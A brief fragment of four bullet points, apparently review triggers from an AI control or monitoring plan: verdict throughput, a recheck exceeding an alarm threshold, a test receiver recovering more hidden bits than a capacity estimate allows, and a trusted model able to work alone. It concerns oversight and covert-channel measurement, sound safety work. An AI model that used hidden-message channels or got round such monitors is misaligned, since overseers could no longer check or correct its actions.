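- The number of files rises, so that 128 verdicts take less than three hours.
- The recheck finds more mistakes than the alarm level allows.
- A test receiver recovers more bits than the calculation permits.
- A trusted model becomes good enough to do the job alone.
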